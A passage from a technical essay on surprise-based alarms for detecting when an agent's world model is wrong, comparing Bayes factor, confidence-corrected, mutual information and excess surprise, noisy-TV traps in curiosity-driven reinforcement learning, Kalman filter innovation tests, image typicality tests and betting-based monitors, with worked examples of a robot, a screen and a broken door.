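The screen is no longer a problem, because a fresh start would predict the images no better than the current belief does. The corridor is still a problem, because its rare failures have ten times the Bayes factor surprise of a shut door, although the model predicts how often they occur. If the probability of a change is 1% per step, a shut door raises it to about 5%, while a failure in the corridor raises it to 34%.

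The average Bayes factor surprise is more informative here. It is exactly 1 whenever the current belief is right, because weighting each ratio by its denominator leaves only the starting probabilities, which add up to 1. The average is 1 at the screen and in the corridor, but 2.78 at the broken door. A frozen screen still goes undetected, because a single repeated image keeps the ratio at 1.

The result also depends on the starting belief. If the robot started out believing that doors open nine times in ten, the ratio at the door would be 1 whatever happened, so it would not reveal the fault. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that if the starting belief makes all observations equally likely, Bayes factor surprise ranks them in the same order as Shannon surprise. Otherwise the two can move in opposite directions. For example, an agent may allow for sudden changes. An outcome that would be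 common after a change then has a lower Shannon surprise, because the agent partly expected it, but a higher Bayes factor surprise, because it suggests that the change has happened.

*Balancing New Against Old Information* (Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, 2016) proposed confidence-corrected surprise for agents whose models are bound to be too simple. The measure is the KL divergence from the agent's current belief to the belief a naive observer would form from the latest observation alone, starting from a flat prior, which treats all models as equally likely.

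Faraji and colleagues illustrate confidence-corrected surprise with coworkers who are waiting to hear which of four candidates will become chief executive. One strongly favours the first candidate, and another has no opinion. Both give the second candidate a one in four chance. If the second candidate gets the job, Shannon surprise is the same for both, but confidence-corrected surprise is higher for the coworker with the firm opinion. The measure is also easy to compute, because the agent does not have to update its belief first.

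Confidence-corrected surprise gives more weight to a firm belief, so it still responds to unexpected results when the agent is confident, and Wang and colleagues argue that it would register the J particle. But it also creates a new kind of false alarm. As an agent tosses a fair coin, its belief narrows around 0.5, while a naive observer's belief after a single toss remains broad. The divergence between the two keeps growing, so each toss becomes more surprising as the agent learns the coin's behavior. The surprise of a toss rises from 0.31 nats at the start to about 1.6 after 100 tosses and 2.7 after 1,000. For the door that opened on 900 of 1,000 attempts, a failure to open has a surprise of about 4.9 nats. A threshold of 4 would catch that failure, but after some 13,000 tosses a fair coin would also set off the alarm on every toss.

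Using a flat prior still requires choosing which quantity it is flat over. A prior that is flat over a coin's bias is not flat over its log-odds. One that is flat over the log-odds gives no usable belief after a single head, because the resulting weights have an infinite total. Modirshanechi and colleagues therefore offer a second version of the measure, which replaces the flat prior with the agent's own starting belief. Like Bayes factor surprise, this version depends on how well someone chose that belief.

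### Mutual information surprise

Wang and colleagues abandon the comparison of beliefs and look at the relationship between a system's inputs x and outputs y. Mutual information, I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y | x), measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output. It is zero if the outputs are pure noise. A constant level of noise in a fixed relationship leaves it unchanged if the agent samples inputs in the same way throughout. Mutual information surprise is the change in its estimated value when m new samples join the first n:

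mutual information surprise = estimate from n + m samples − estimate from n samples

The alarm sounds if the change falls outside these limits, where ρ is the permitted probability of a false alarm:

log(n + m) − log n ± √(2m log(2/ρ)) · log(n + m) / (n + m)

The first part allows for a bias in the estimate. If x and y can take far more values than there are samples, nearly every sample is unique, and the estimate is close to log n whatever the true relationship between x and y. The estimate therefore rises as data arrive, even if nothing has changed. The second part allows for chance variation. With 100 old samples, 20 new ones and ρ = 0.1, this part is 0.44 nats in each direction.

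To compare the measures, Wang and colleagues simulated a rule in which y is the last digit of x. An agent began with 100 samples where x was between 0 and 30, then received new data under six conditions. They computed Shannon surprise from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and its uncertainty at each input. For Bayesian surprise, they used the postdictive version, which is the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after an update. They also tried running totals of both measures, over all new samples and over the last 20.

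| New data | Relationship between x and y | Mutual information surprise |
|---|---|---|
| x from 30 to 100 | Unchanged | Within the limits |
| The same pair, (7, 7), 100 times | Unchanged | Below the lower limit |
| x from 30 to 100, y a random digit | Noise replaces the rule | Below the lower limit |
| x from 30 to 500, always far from earlier samples | Unchanged | Above the upper limit |
| x from 0 to 30, after initial samples with random y | The rule replaces noise | Above the upper limit |
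| x above 30, with every output lowered by 10 | New rule in the new region | Above the upper limit |

All six results matched Wang and colleagues' predictions. Shannon and Bayesian surprise for single samples mostly fluctuated without a clear pattern. The running totals were smoother but hard to interpret. For example, when the agent saw the same pair 100 times, total Bayesian surprise rose over the whole run and fell over the last 20 samples.

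The comparison was not quite even. Wang and colleagues judged the older measures by the shape of their curves and gave them no alarm thresholds, so the simulations provide no false-alarm rates to compare. The Gaussian process also could not represent a repeating pattern, and its predictions for x above 30 would have been poor at first, so at least some of the spikes that Wang and colleagues dismiss as erratic were probably correct signs of a bad model. The limits rest on two assumptions that the simulations did not meet. The first is that there are far fewer samples than possible outputs, but the simulations had only ten or twenty possible outputs. Wang and colleagues adjusted the limits for this small number. The second is that there are far fewer new samples than old ones, but one condition added 100 new samples to 100 old ones.

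The measure has a more basic limitation as a test for model failure, because its calculation does not involve the agent's model. Two of the five alarms came when the rule was unchanged and only the choice of inputs differed. Wang and colleagues want those alarms because a policy can use them to adjust how the agent explores, but an agent would be mistaken to take them as signs of a wrong model. Conversely, if a robot's left and right controls were swapped, the mutual information between command and movement would stay the same, although every prediction would now be wrong. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, this system would be "well-regulated". The estimate of mutual information might still fall for a while, because it pools old data with new data that contradict them.

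The simulations also never tested a source that was equally noisy from beginning to end, which is the case that causes trouble for Shannon surprise. Four of the six conditions had no noise at all, and in the other two the noise either appeared or disappeared when the new data began.

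## What did the noisy-TV experiments show?

Researchers who build curious agents have known since at least 1991 that noise can be confused with model error. A curious agent learns by reinforcement, so it comes to favour actions that earn rewards. Some tasks offer almost no rewards. In a maze, for example, the only one may be at the exit. The designer therefore adds a reward for surprise, so that the agent goes where its model predicts badly and gathers the data the model needs. A surprise alarm uses the same quantity to flag a possible problem.

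### From boredom to the television

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an early version of the idea. A controller earns a reward whenever its world model makes a wrong prediction. As the model learns, its errors and the resulting rewards shrink, and the controller moves on. But if part of the world is random, the model keeps making mistakes there, so the rewards don't fade and the controller stays.

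Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward improvement instead of error. A second module learns how reliable the model's predictions are in each situation, and the controller earns a reward when that reliability increases. Schmidhuber tested this in a small world with 100 states, where some reactions to the agent's actions were random and the others were predictable. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times as fast as with random exploration. The paper includes no comparison with a controller that seeks errors, so the experiment supports the remedy but does not show how badly noise would have trapped the older design.

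*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) contrasts two agents that learn nothing. One always stays in the dark, where it can predict everything, and the other sits in front of a screen of unpredictable white noise. Rewarding an agent for prediction error would keep it out of the dark room, but it would also keep it watching the screen.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari video games, and rewarded them only for the Shannon surprise of what they saw next, computed as a squared error. Many agents learned to play well without receiving the game's score, and one discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

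Burda and colleagues saw no agents trapped by noise in these games, so they built a test to produce the problem. The agent started in a virtual maze of nine rooms, in the room furthest from the goal. Agents rewarded only at the goal never found it, while those also rewarded for surprise typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though in some long runs the agent still learned to reach the goal consistently.

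As with surprise alarms, the cause is that average surprise includes the entropy of the process. Burda and colleagues point out that even with a perfect model, the agent's expected reward is that entropy, so the agent seeks out the most random events it can find. In the world of the screen, the corridor and the broken door, a curious robot would get 4 bits of reward per step at the screen forever. At the door, the only place with anything left to learn, it would get 1.74 bits per step at first and 1 bit once its model had learned how often the door opens.

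OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* compares the agent to a gambler at a slot machine. It also describes a subtler source of noise in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The game is largely deterministic, but researchers often add a faulty controller that sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, which stops agents from memorising a winning sequence. It also makes the moment of passing from one room to the next unpredictable, so each doorway has a similar effect to a noisy TV, on a smaller scale.

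### Four sources of error

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four reasons why a prediction error may be high:

| Source | Why the error is high | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | The model has seen few similar cases | The first visit to a new room |
| Randomness | The outcome is random | Static on a television, a coin toss |
| Misspecification | The model lacks necessary information or is too simple | A coin that alternates, predicted by a model that assumes independent tosses |
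| Learning dynamics | Training fails to find the best model available | A network stuck with poor settings |

Prediction error is a good guide for exploration only when it comes from a lack of data. The size of an error does not indicate its source, and in practice several sources contribute at once.

Their method, random network distillation (RND), replaces the prediction problem with an artificial one. A neural network with fixed, random settings turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers from the same observation, and its error is the agent's reward. The numbers depend only on the observation, so there is nothing random to predict. The designer can also give both networks the same structure, which ensures that the second can copy the first. Most of the remaining error comes from unfamiliar observations. The best RND agent often found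 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. OpenAI called the method "immune" to the noisy-TV problem.

Later experiments contradict that claim. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) found that a television trapped RND agents in two video games. They suggest the large number of new images was the reason. RND doesn't have to predict which image comes next, but it still rewards the agent for seeing a new one. The robot's screen has only 16 images, which the second network would soon learn. But a screen with 200 random black-or-white pixels has about 10⁶⁰ possible images, so practically every image the agent sees is new.

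### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own agent predicts how noisy each observation will be. For every pixel y, its network gives a mean m and a variance v. Training minimises this quantity:

(y − m)² / (2v) + (λ/2) log v

The network can reduce the first term by giving a high variance to pixels it cannot predict. The second term makes high variances costly, so the network gains nothing by giving them to every pixel. The setting λ controls that cost, and with λ = 1 the formula is the Shannon surprise of a Gaussian prediction, apart from a constant. The agent's reward is the squared error minus the predicted variance, multiplied by a second setting η and averaged over all pixels:

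(y − m)² − ηv

Of the two sensors from the discussion of squared error, the first has an average squared error of 4, all of it noise, and the second has 3.25, of which only 1 is noise. If the variance estimates are right and η = 1, the reward is 4 − 4 = 0 for the first sensor and 3.25 − 1 = 2.25 for the second. The agent would then study the second sensor, which is the one its model gets wrong.

But the network gets no information during training about which errors are noise. With λ = 1, the training formula is lowest when v equals the average squared error, whatever causes the error. At the second sensor, v can therefore rise to 3.25 if the predicted mean is slow to improve, and the reward falls to zero while the model is still wrong. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method may subtract more than noise. They add that variance estimates can be unreliable for unfamiliar data,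 which is what an exploring agent collects.

They first tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image of a 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary network kept giving much higher rewards for the random pairs, but the new network eventually rewarded both kinds equally. They then tried a simple world of four or six rooms, where one otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random values. Ordinary curious agents visited far fewer places when this action was available, but the new agents were almost unaffected.

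In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, an extra action replaced the next frame with an unrelated photograph. The new agent did better than all its rivals when the photographs were available, but RND did better than the new agent without them. In these games, Mavor-Parker and colleagues subtracted twice the estimated variance by setting η to 2. If the estimate is accurate, noise then earns a negative reward on average, which gives the agent a reason to avoid it. The results therefore show that the agent did not get stuck on the photographs, but not that it estimated the noise accurately.

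They also found a noise trap that no researcher had added. In the Atari game *Bank Heist*, the player drives a getaway car through a maze, and the banks move to random places each time the car leaves and returns. A curious agent learned to leave and return endlessly, dropping dynamite whose explosions it could not predict. It explored less of the maze, but its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. With the noise subtracted, the agent explored more and scored less, so a high score does not rule out a noise trap.

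### Rewarding a fall in error

Learning progress is the fall in a model's error as it learns. Learning cannot reduce the error caused by noise, so progress should show whether an error is worth pursuing, but progress is hard to measure.

The simplest method trains the model on an observation and measures how much its error on that observation falls. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for a fair coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, and each update moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the outcome. After a head, the prediction rises to 0.55 and the error falls from 0.5 to 0.45. This apparent progress averages 0.05 per toss indefinitely, because each update moves the prediction towards an outcome the model has already seen, but the next toss is no easier to predict.

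Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid this by measuring the current model's error on new observations. Their agent has two networks:

1. The dynamics model predicts the next observation, and the agent records the logarithm of its mean squared error.
2. The error model learns from recent records how large an error the previous version of the dynamics model would make in each situation.
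3. The reward is the error model's estimate minus the current model's actual error.

At a noisy source, the old and new versions of the model make equally large errors on average, so the rewards cancel out over time. Where the model is learning, the new version makes smaller errors, so the average reward is positive.

Hou and colleagues prove that, if the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, which is the Bayesian surprise of the data. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the proof gives only a lower bound on the reward, so a higher reward does not guarantee that the model learned more.

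On the handwritten digits, the rewards for both kinds of pair settled near zero after about 150 steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400 steps, and before then its rewards differed enough to make an agent favour the random pairs for a while. Hou and colleagues also built a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. Their agent visited the most places of any method tested when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when standing idle produced random photographs (1,340). Without noise, a rival method visited the most (1,276).

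The benefit also depended on noise in MountainCar, a task where an agent controls a car in a valley. Without noise, the learning-progress agent covered 77% of the possible combinations of position and speed, while an agent that used disagreement among several models covered 91%. When the researchers added an action that produced random observations, the learning-progress agent led by 67% to 61%. That lead is uncertain because there were only five runs and the learning-progress results had a standard deviation of almost 15 percentage points. The evidence that learning progress loses less coverage to noise is stronger, because one agent that used plain prediction error fell from 91% to 13%.

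Slow learning makes progress hard to detect. When the door breaks after 1,000 attempts, the robot needs another 1,000 to lower its estimate from 90% to 70%. Over those attempts, its average surprise falls by about 0.6 bits, or 0.0006 bits per attempt. Surprise can differ by one to three bits from one attempt to the next, so a learning-progress reward for the door would be too small to distinguish from this variation.

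A change in the noise can also look like learning. If the static on a television faded so that the average squared error halved, Hou and colleagues' reward would average log 2, or about 0.69, until the error model adjusted, even though the dynamics model had learned nothing. If the static grew stronger, the reward would turn negative, as if the dynamics model had become worse.

### Learning how much error will remain

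In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) compare the model's current error with the error that will remain after training. They start from the broader goal of rewarding each update for reducing the model's error on everything the agent has seen so far. Measuring this directly would mean testing the model on the agent's whole history at every step. But when they add up the changes over a full run, the intermediate errors cancel, so the total gain on an observation is its error when the agent saw it minus its error at the end of training.

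This difference is also what an ideal alarm would measure. If the model can represent the true process and has enough data, learning removes all the mismatch and leaves only the entropy:

| Place | Average surprise now (bits) | After learning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen with 16 random images | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Corridor | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Broken door | 1.74 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Screen frozen on one image | 4 | 0 | 4 |

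The difference is zero wherever the model is right, and it even exposes the frozen screen.

The agent does not know the final error in advance, so Bhaskara and Wang train a small network, the critic, to estimate it. At each step, the agent measures the world model's prediction error, trains the model on the observation, and measures the error again. The critic learns to predict this second error from the agent's location, and the reward is the first error minus the critic's prediction. A single measurement after training is an unreliable estimate of the final error, as the coin example shows, but the critic combines many of them. Its task is also easier than the world model's, because it predicts only the size of the error, not what the agent will see.

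Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell displays 200 black-or-white pixels. In the left half, a cell shows the same picture at every visit, and neighbouring cells have related pictures. In the right half, every visit produces a new random picture, for which even the best prediction has an error of about 7.07. The agent starts in the right half, next to the boundary. After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's average error on the learnable left half, over five runs:

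| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error on the learnable half | Share of late steps spent there |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | About 0% |
| RND, given the pictures | 6.84 | 1% |
| Visiting rarely seen cells | 5.59 | 59% |
| One-step fall in error | 2.94 | 32% |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 | 43% |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.22 | 53% |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 | 71% |
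| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 | 95% |

The agent that sought prediction error moved into the random half and stayed there, and its model ended up no better on the learnable half than an untrained one. The RND agent that received the pictures also got stuck in the random half, but the one that received its position on the grid did not, because positions repeat.

The simplest form of learning progress did worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang note that random movement was a strong competitor because the grid has no obstacles and the learnable half begins next to the starting cell. Their explanation of the results, that better methods spend more time where there is something to learn, is incomplete. The agent that sought rarely seen cells spent more time in the learnable half than the random agent, yet its model was far worse. A version of the critic that used a simple lookup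 table spent only 32% of its late steps there and still reached an error of 1.91.

In the random half, where noise was the only source of error, the critic learned quickly, and its estimate was within 5% of the true value by step 400. In the learnable half, its estimate rose for about the first 500 steps before declining, because the world model was still making large errors after each update. If the world model learned much more slowly, the critic would keep mistaking learnable pictures for noise.

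The critic also cannot distinguish noise from errors the model will never overcome. Bhaskara and Wang consider this an advantage, because an explorer should not waste time on what its model is too limited to learn. For an alarm, it is a serious flaw. With the alternating coin, for example, an agent that assumes independent tosses has the same surprise before and after learning, so the difference is zero even though the model is wrong.

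A change in the noise is also a problem here. If a predictable cell became random, the reward would jump and stay high until the critic learned the new level. The strength of the noise stayed constant during each run in this grid and in the environments used by Hou et al. and Mavor-Parker et al., so the results do not show how quickly any of the three methods would recover from a change.

### What carries over to alarms

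A curious agent and a surprise alarm can both mistake noise for model error. The curious agent then approaches the noise and wastes time there, while an agent monitored by the alarm may halt or stay away.

Approaching the noise can correct the critic's mistake. According to Bhaskara and Wang, if their critic underestimates the noise in a cell, the reward there stays high and the agent keeps returning. Each visit gives the critic more data, until its estimate is right and the agent moves on. An agent that avoids places with alarms doesn't collect this data, so the estimate stays too low and the agent may avoid a harmless screen indefinitely.

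The researchers also counted places visited, points scored and final errors, which don't measure an alarm's reliability. A curious agent can tolerate many wrong rewards if, on average, the rewards lead it to useful places, whereas an alarm needs a rule for when to sound. The researchers reported no false-alarm rates. They also did not break anything that an agent had already learned to predict, so the experiments cannot show how often these methods would miss a fault.

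A learning-progress reward would at first give a robot a reason to avoid a broken door. When the door's mechanism fails, the robot's average surprise jumps from 0.47 to 1.74 bits, which makes progress strongly negative in the one place where the robot's model is wrong. Progress turns positive only when the model starts to adapt, so it is more useful for checking an alarm than for raising one. If surprise falls as the model learns while the process stays the same, the model had something to learn. If surprise does not fall, the cause may be noise, slow learning or a model that is too simple.

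Even this check needs a model that is still learning, and many deployed models are frozen. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agents built on large language models. Such an agent can act, observe the results and add them to the text it works from, but the model's internal settings do not change. The paper leaves open whether processing that text could be a kind of learning. If a frozen model's predictions do not improve in this way, its learning progress is zero at both the random screen and the broken door.

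Amayuelas and colleagues suggest that the part that learns could be a separate set of hypotheses, or a memory that the agent updates as it goes, rather than the language model itself. A designer could also train a small model alongside a frozen one and check whether the small model's errors fall below the frozen model's. But the small model would need repeated attempts at the door to learn that the door is broken, and in a dangerous setting an alarm should prevent those attempts.

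## Does subtracting the expected noise repair the alarm?

An agent can subtract the noise that its model already predicts. If the model is right, its own probabilities determine how much Shannon surprise the agent will see on average. This expected surprise is the entropy of the predictive distribution q, written H(q), and the agent can calculate it before each observation. Excess surprise is what remains after the subtraction:

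excess surprise = −log q(x) − H(q)

On the robot's working screen, every image has a surprise of 4 bits and the model's expected surprise is also 4 bits, so the excess is always zero. The number of equally likely possibilities no longer matters either, so a dart has zero excess surprise whether the board has 20 equal regions or 1,000.

| Place | Expected surprise (bits) | Excess surprise of each outcome | Average excess | Standard deviation |
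|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 4 | 0 for every image | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | 0.08 | −0.07 if the robot advances, 6.56 if it does not | 0 | 0.66 |
| Working door | 0.47 | −0.32 if it opens, 2.85 if it stays shut | 0 | 0.95 |
| Broken door | 0.47 | The same | 1.27 | 1.58 |

A threshold on single observations still fails, because a harmless failure in the corridor has more than twice the excess of a shut door. But averages now work, because they are zero wherever the model is right and 1.27 bits at the broken door.

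About six attempts at the door give strong evidence. Over six attempts at a working door, the total excess has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.3 bits. At the broken door the total averages 7.6 bits, which is 3.3 standard deviations higher. The broken door typically stays shut three times in six, and the probability that a working door stays shut at least that often is 1.6%. A bell curve would put the probability of such a high total at a working door at one in 2,000, but six attempts are too few for that approximation. Ten attempts with five failures are much more convincing, since a working door fails at least five times in only about one of every 600 sets of ten attempts.

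Under a correct model, a running total of excess surprise has no upward drift, unlike a total of plain surprise, but its random fluctuations add up and will eventually push it past any fixed threshold. The threshold therefore has to rise with the number of observations.

### Subtracting the smallest possible surprise

Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, use a different baseline. They work for Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars, and wanted to measure when another driver does something unexpected. Shannon surprise was awkward for this because even the most likely manoeuvre has some and because, as with the dartboard, the value depends on how finely the analyst divides up a car's possible positions. Their measure, residual information, subtracts the surprise of the most likely outcome:

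residual information = log [max q / q(x)]

This measure is zero when the most likely outcome occurs, and it does not depend on the size of the divisions. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues illustrated it with a car that cut in and a car that braked abruptly during a right turn, but two recorded events are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

Wang and colleagues note that residual information is zero for every throw at their dartboard. They object that finding the most likely outcome requires an all-knowing oracle. That would be true if q were the real distribution, but an alarm needs only the model's most likely outcome, which the agent can usually calculate or approximate.

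The choice of baseline is a bigger problem, because residual information subtracts the minimum surprise instead of the mean. Suppose one of the screen's 16 images appears half the time and the others share the remaining half equally. A correct model then gives each of the 15 rarer images a residual information of 3.9 bits, compared with 3.2 bits for a shut door. The average is also higher at this harmless screen (1.95 bits) than at the broken door (1.58 bits). Average excess surprise subtracts the mean, so it would be zero at the screen.

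### The same test in Kalman filters

Engineers who track aircraft and vehicles already use a form of excess surprise. A Kalman filter is a program that estimates a moving object's state, such as its position and speed, from noisy measurements. It predicts each measurement along with a covariance matrix S, which describes how far the measurement is likely to fall from the prediction. The difference between the two is the innovation, ν. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) is:

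NIS = νᵀS⁻¹ν

For a single quantity, the normalized innovation squared (NIS) is the squared prediction error divided by the predicted variance. If the filter's model is right and the noise is Gaussian, the NIS of m measured quantities averages m. Engineers take an average well above m to mean that the filter underestimates its errors, and an average well below m to mean that it overestimates them (Or, 2025, *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*).

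For Gaussian predictions, excess surprise in nats is exactly (NIS − m)/2, so the two tests are equivalent. Either test corrects the earlier mistake with the two sensors, where the noisier sensor had the larger squared error even though only the other sensor's prediction was wrong. If the filter is given each sensor's true noise level, the NIS averages 1 for the noisier sensor and 3.25 for the other.

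Subtracting the average does not remove the fluctuations around it. Suppose the robot sees the door through a camera with 10,000 pixels, each with independent Gaussian noise, and computes one excess surprise for the whole image. The noise alone gives this value a standard deviation of about 71 nats, while the broken door raises its average by only 0.88 nats. The robot would need about 58,000 attempts for the total to be three standard deviations above zero, compared with about five if the alarm used only whether the door opened.

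Many filters also use a "gate", which rejects measurements with a high NIS as outliers. As Or shows, the NIS of the accepted measurements then averages less than m even when the model is perfect. With two measured quantities and a gate that should accept 95% of measurements, Or's formula gives an average of 1.69 instead of 2. An engineer who expects 2 may conclude that the filter overestimates the noise and reduce the estimate, which tightens the gate and rejects more good measurements. In Or's simulations, a filter that tuned itself to the usual value of m settled on the wrong noise level, while one that allowed for the gate stayed close to the right level.

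A gate can also hide a real fault. If the errors have four times the variance that the filter predicts, the NIS averages 8 over all measurements but only 2.6 over the accepted ones. The filter would reject 47% of its measurements instead of 5%, so the rejection rate is the better warning here.

Adding several errors into one number can hide a fault too. If the normalised squared error averages 1.8 in one direction and 0.2 in another, the total averages 2, the same as for a correct filter. *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications* (2024) proposes a matrix version of the NIS that keeps the directions separate.

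A filter can also be overconfident when its NIS is low. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals on an End-to-End O-RAN Simulation Testbed* (2026) reports an average NIS of 0.55 for a filter tracking simulated drones by radio, where a correct filter would average 3. Yet comparing the filter's estimates with the drones' true positions and speeds, which only a simulation can provide, showed that it was overconfident. Changing the assumed measurement noise could not fix both problems, because increasing it would lower the NIS further and reducing it would worsen the overconfidence. The paper attributes the overconfidence to two effects that its two-dimensional filter cannot represent.

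### Typicality tests for images

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to image models that had assigned lower surprise to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones. The paper explains this using a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. The probability density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √d standard deviations away, because there is much more space at that distance. A sample at the centre would be very unusual despite its very low surprise. The paper's test therefore flags a batch of images if its average surprise is too far above or below the model's entropy.

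They set the threshold using familiar images kept out of training, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1%. Glow and PixelCNN in the table are two kinds of image model.

| Model and training images | New images | Flagged, batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, house numbers | Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, animals and vehicles | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
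| Glow, varied photographs (ImageNet) | Animals and vehicles | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Handwritten digits | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The actual false-alarm rate was between 0 and 5%. In 2019, the test was a clear improvement on a one-sided threshold, which could not have flagged the house numbers. But the PixelCNN trained on clothing gave letters almost the same range of surprise as clothing, so larger batches did not help. A Glow model trained on celebrities' faces had the same problem with animals and vehicles. Their average surprise was even closer to the entropy estimate than that of new faces.

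Another test in the same study compared richer features of the images and flagged every batch of ten letters. It did worse on the digits, flagging only 27% of batches of ten, while the typicality test flagged all of them.

Researchers still use typicality tests. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applied one to single images, the hardest case, and reported better detection than earlier models. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) includes one in its benchmark methods for brain recordings.

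In practice these tests subtract the model's average surprise on familiar data rather than the model's own entropy. Nalisnick and colleagues found that detection was much better when they subtracted the average for the training images, and the brain-recording benchmark uses held-out familiar data in the same way. That average already includes any mismatch between the model and the familiar data, so the test can detect that the data have changed, but a model that was wrong from the start will look normal.

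### Wrong models with no excess surprise

Even with the exact entropy, the subtraction has a basic limit. Average surprise is H(p) + KL(p‖q), where p is the true distribution, so subtracting H(q) gives:

average excess surprise = KL(p‖q) + H(p) − H(q)

An alarm should respond only to the KL divergence. To isolate it, the agent would have to subtract the true entropy H(p), which it does not know. It subtracts the predicted entropy instead, and the difference between the two entropies can cancel or outweigh the divergence. In the last row of the next table, the model predicts that the robot drives straight with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. A worn wheel then makes every slip go left.

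| Fault | KL divergence | True entropy | Predicted entropy | Average excess (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door opens half the time | 0.74 | 1 | 0.47 | 1.27 |
| The door always opens | 0.15 | 0 | 0.47 | −0.32 |
| The screen freezes on one image | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Every slip goes left | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0 |

A two-sided alarm can detect the door that always opens, because a door with a 0.9 chance of opening would open 44 times in a row less than 1% of the time. But neither a one-sided nor a two-sided alarm can detect the frozen screen, because the surprise stays at 4 bits and the excess at zero however long the robot watches.

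The reason is easier to see in another form of the same equation:

average excess surprise = sum over all x of [p(x) − q(x)] × [−log q(x)]

Each error in a probability is weighted by the outcome's surprise. If the model gives two outcomes the same probability, moving true probability from one to the other doesn't change the average excess surprise. A model that gives all outcomes the same probability has zero excess surprise whatever happens.

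### Comparing the model with a rival

The unknown entropy H(p) drops out if the agent compares two models on the same observations. The difference between their average surprises is the difference between their KL divergences from the truth, with no noise term left:

average surprise of q − average surprise of r = KL(p‖q) − KL(p‖r)

Henzinger and colleagues built a "differential" monitor on this principle. It uses bounded scores instead of Shannon surprise, and it could often identify the better of two models after a few hundred observations. The result depends on the rival model, r. If the rival also assigns equal probability to all 16 images, both models predict the frozen screen equally badly. A rival that predicts the last image will repeat would score better immediately.

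Research on images moved in a similar direction after the typicality test. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reviews methods that compare a model with a second model, and methods that correct the model's surprise for the complexity of each image, measured for example by the size of the compressed file. When file size is the measure, an ordinary compression program serves as the second model. More recent methods examine the model's internal representation of an image instead of relying on surprise alone.

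Kim and Yoon instead add more random noise to an image the less it resembles stored training examples, and then measure the model's surprise at the result. Across ten pairs of image collections, this restored the expected order, with higher surprise for unfamiliar images. But a version that discarded the image and gave the model only the noise performed about as well. In that version, all the information about the image comes from the comparison with stored examples, and the surprise only reflects how much noise the method added.

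### Errors that cancel on the windy line

Experiments by Kurečka and colleagues (October 2026) show how often such blind spots matter. On their windy line, the model predicts that every step succeeds 75% of the time, but steps to the right actually succeed 95% of the time and steps to the left 55%. The average excess surprise is therefore −0.317 bits for a step to the right and +0.317 bits for a step to the left. These values cancel exactly if the agent steps in each direction equally often.

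The scores in Henzinger and colleagues' original monitor cancel in the same way. One of them, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between each outcome's predicted probability and its actual value, which is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A successful step scores 0.125 and a slip 1.125, so the model's expected score is 0.375. The real average is 0.175 for steps to the right and 0.575 for steps to the left, or 0.375 overall. The monitor subtracts the expected score from the observed one, and the difference averages zero, so it doesn't detect the model's error.

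Kurečka and colleagues compare monitors by treating each one as a gambler who bets against the model. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each step, sets a payoff for every possible outcome. The average payoff may not exceed 1 under any model in the uncertainty set. The payoff for the actual outcome then multiplies the gambler's wealth. If the model is right, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an alarm set at 20 limits false alarms over the whole run.

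For a step to the right, for example, the gambler might set a payoff of 1.1 for success and 0.4 for a slip. The uncertainty set allows a success rate of at most 0.85, so the average payoff is at most 0.995 and the bet is fair. In the real wind, success is more common, so the wealth grows. If the agent always stepped right, the wealth would reach 20 after about 67 steps.

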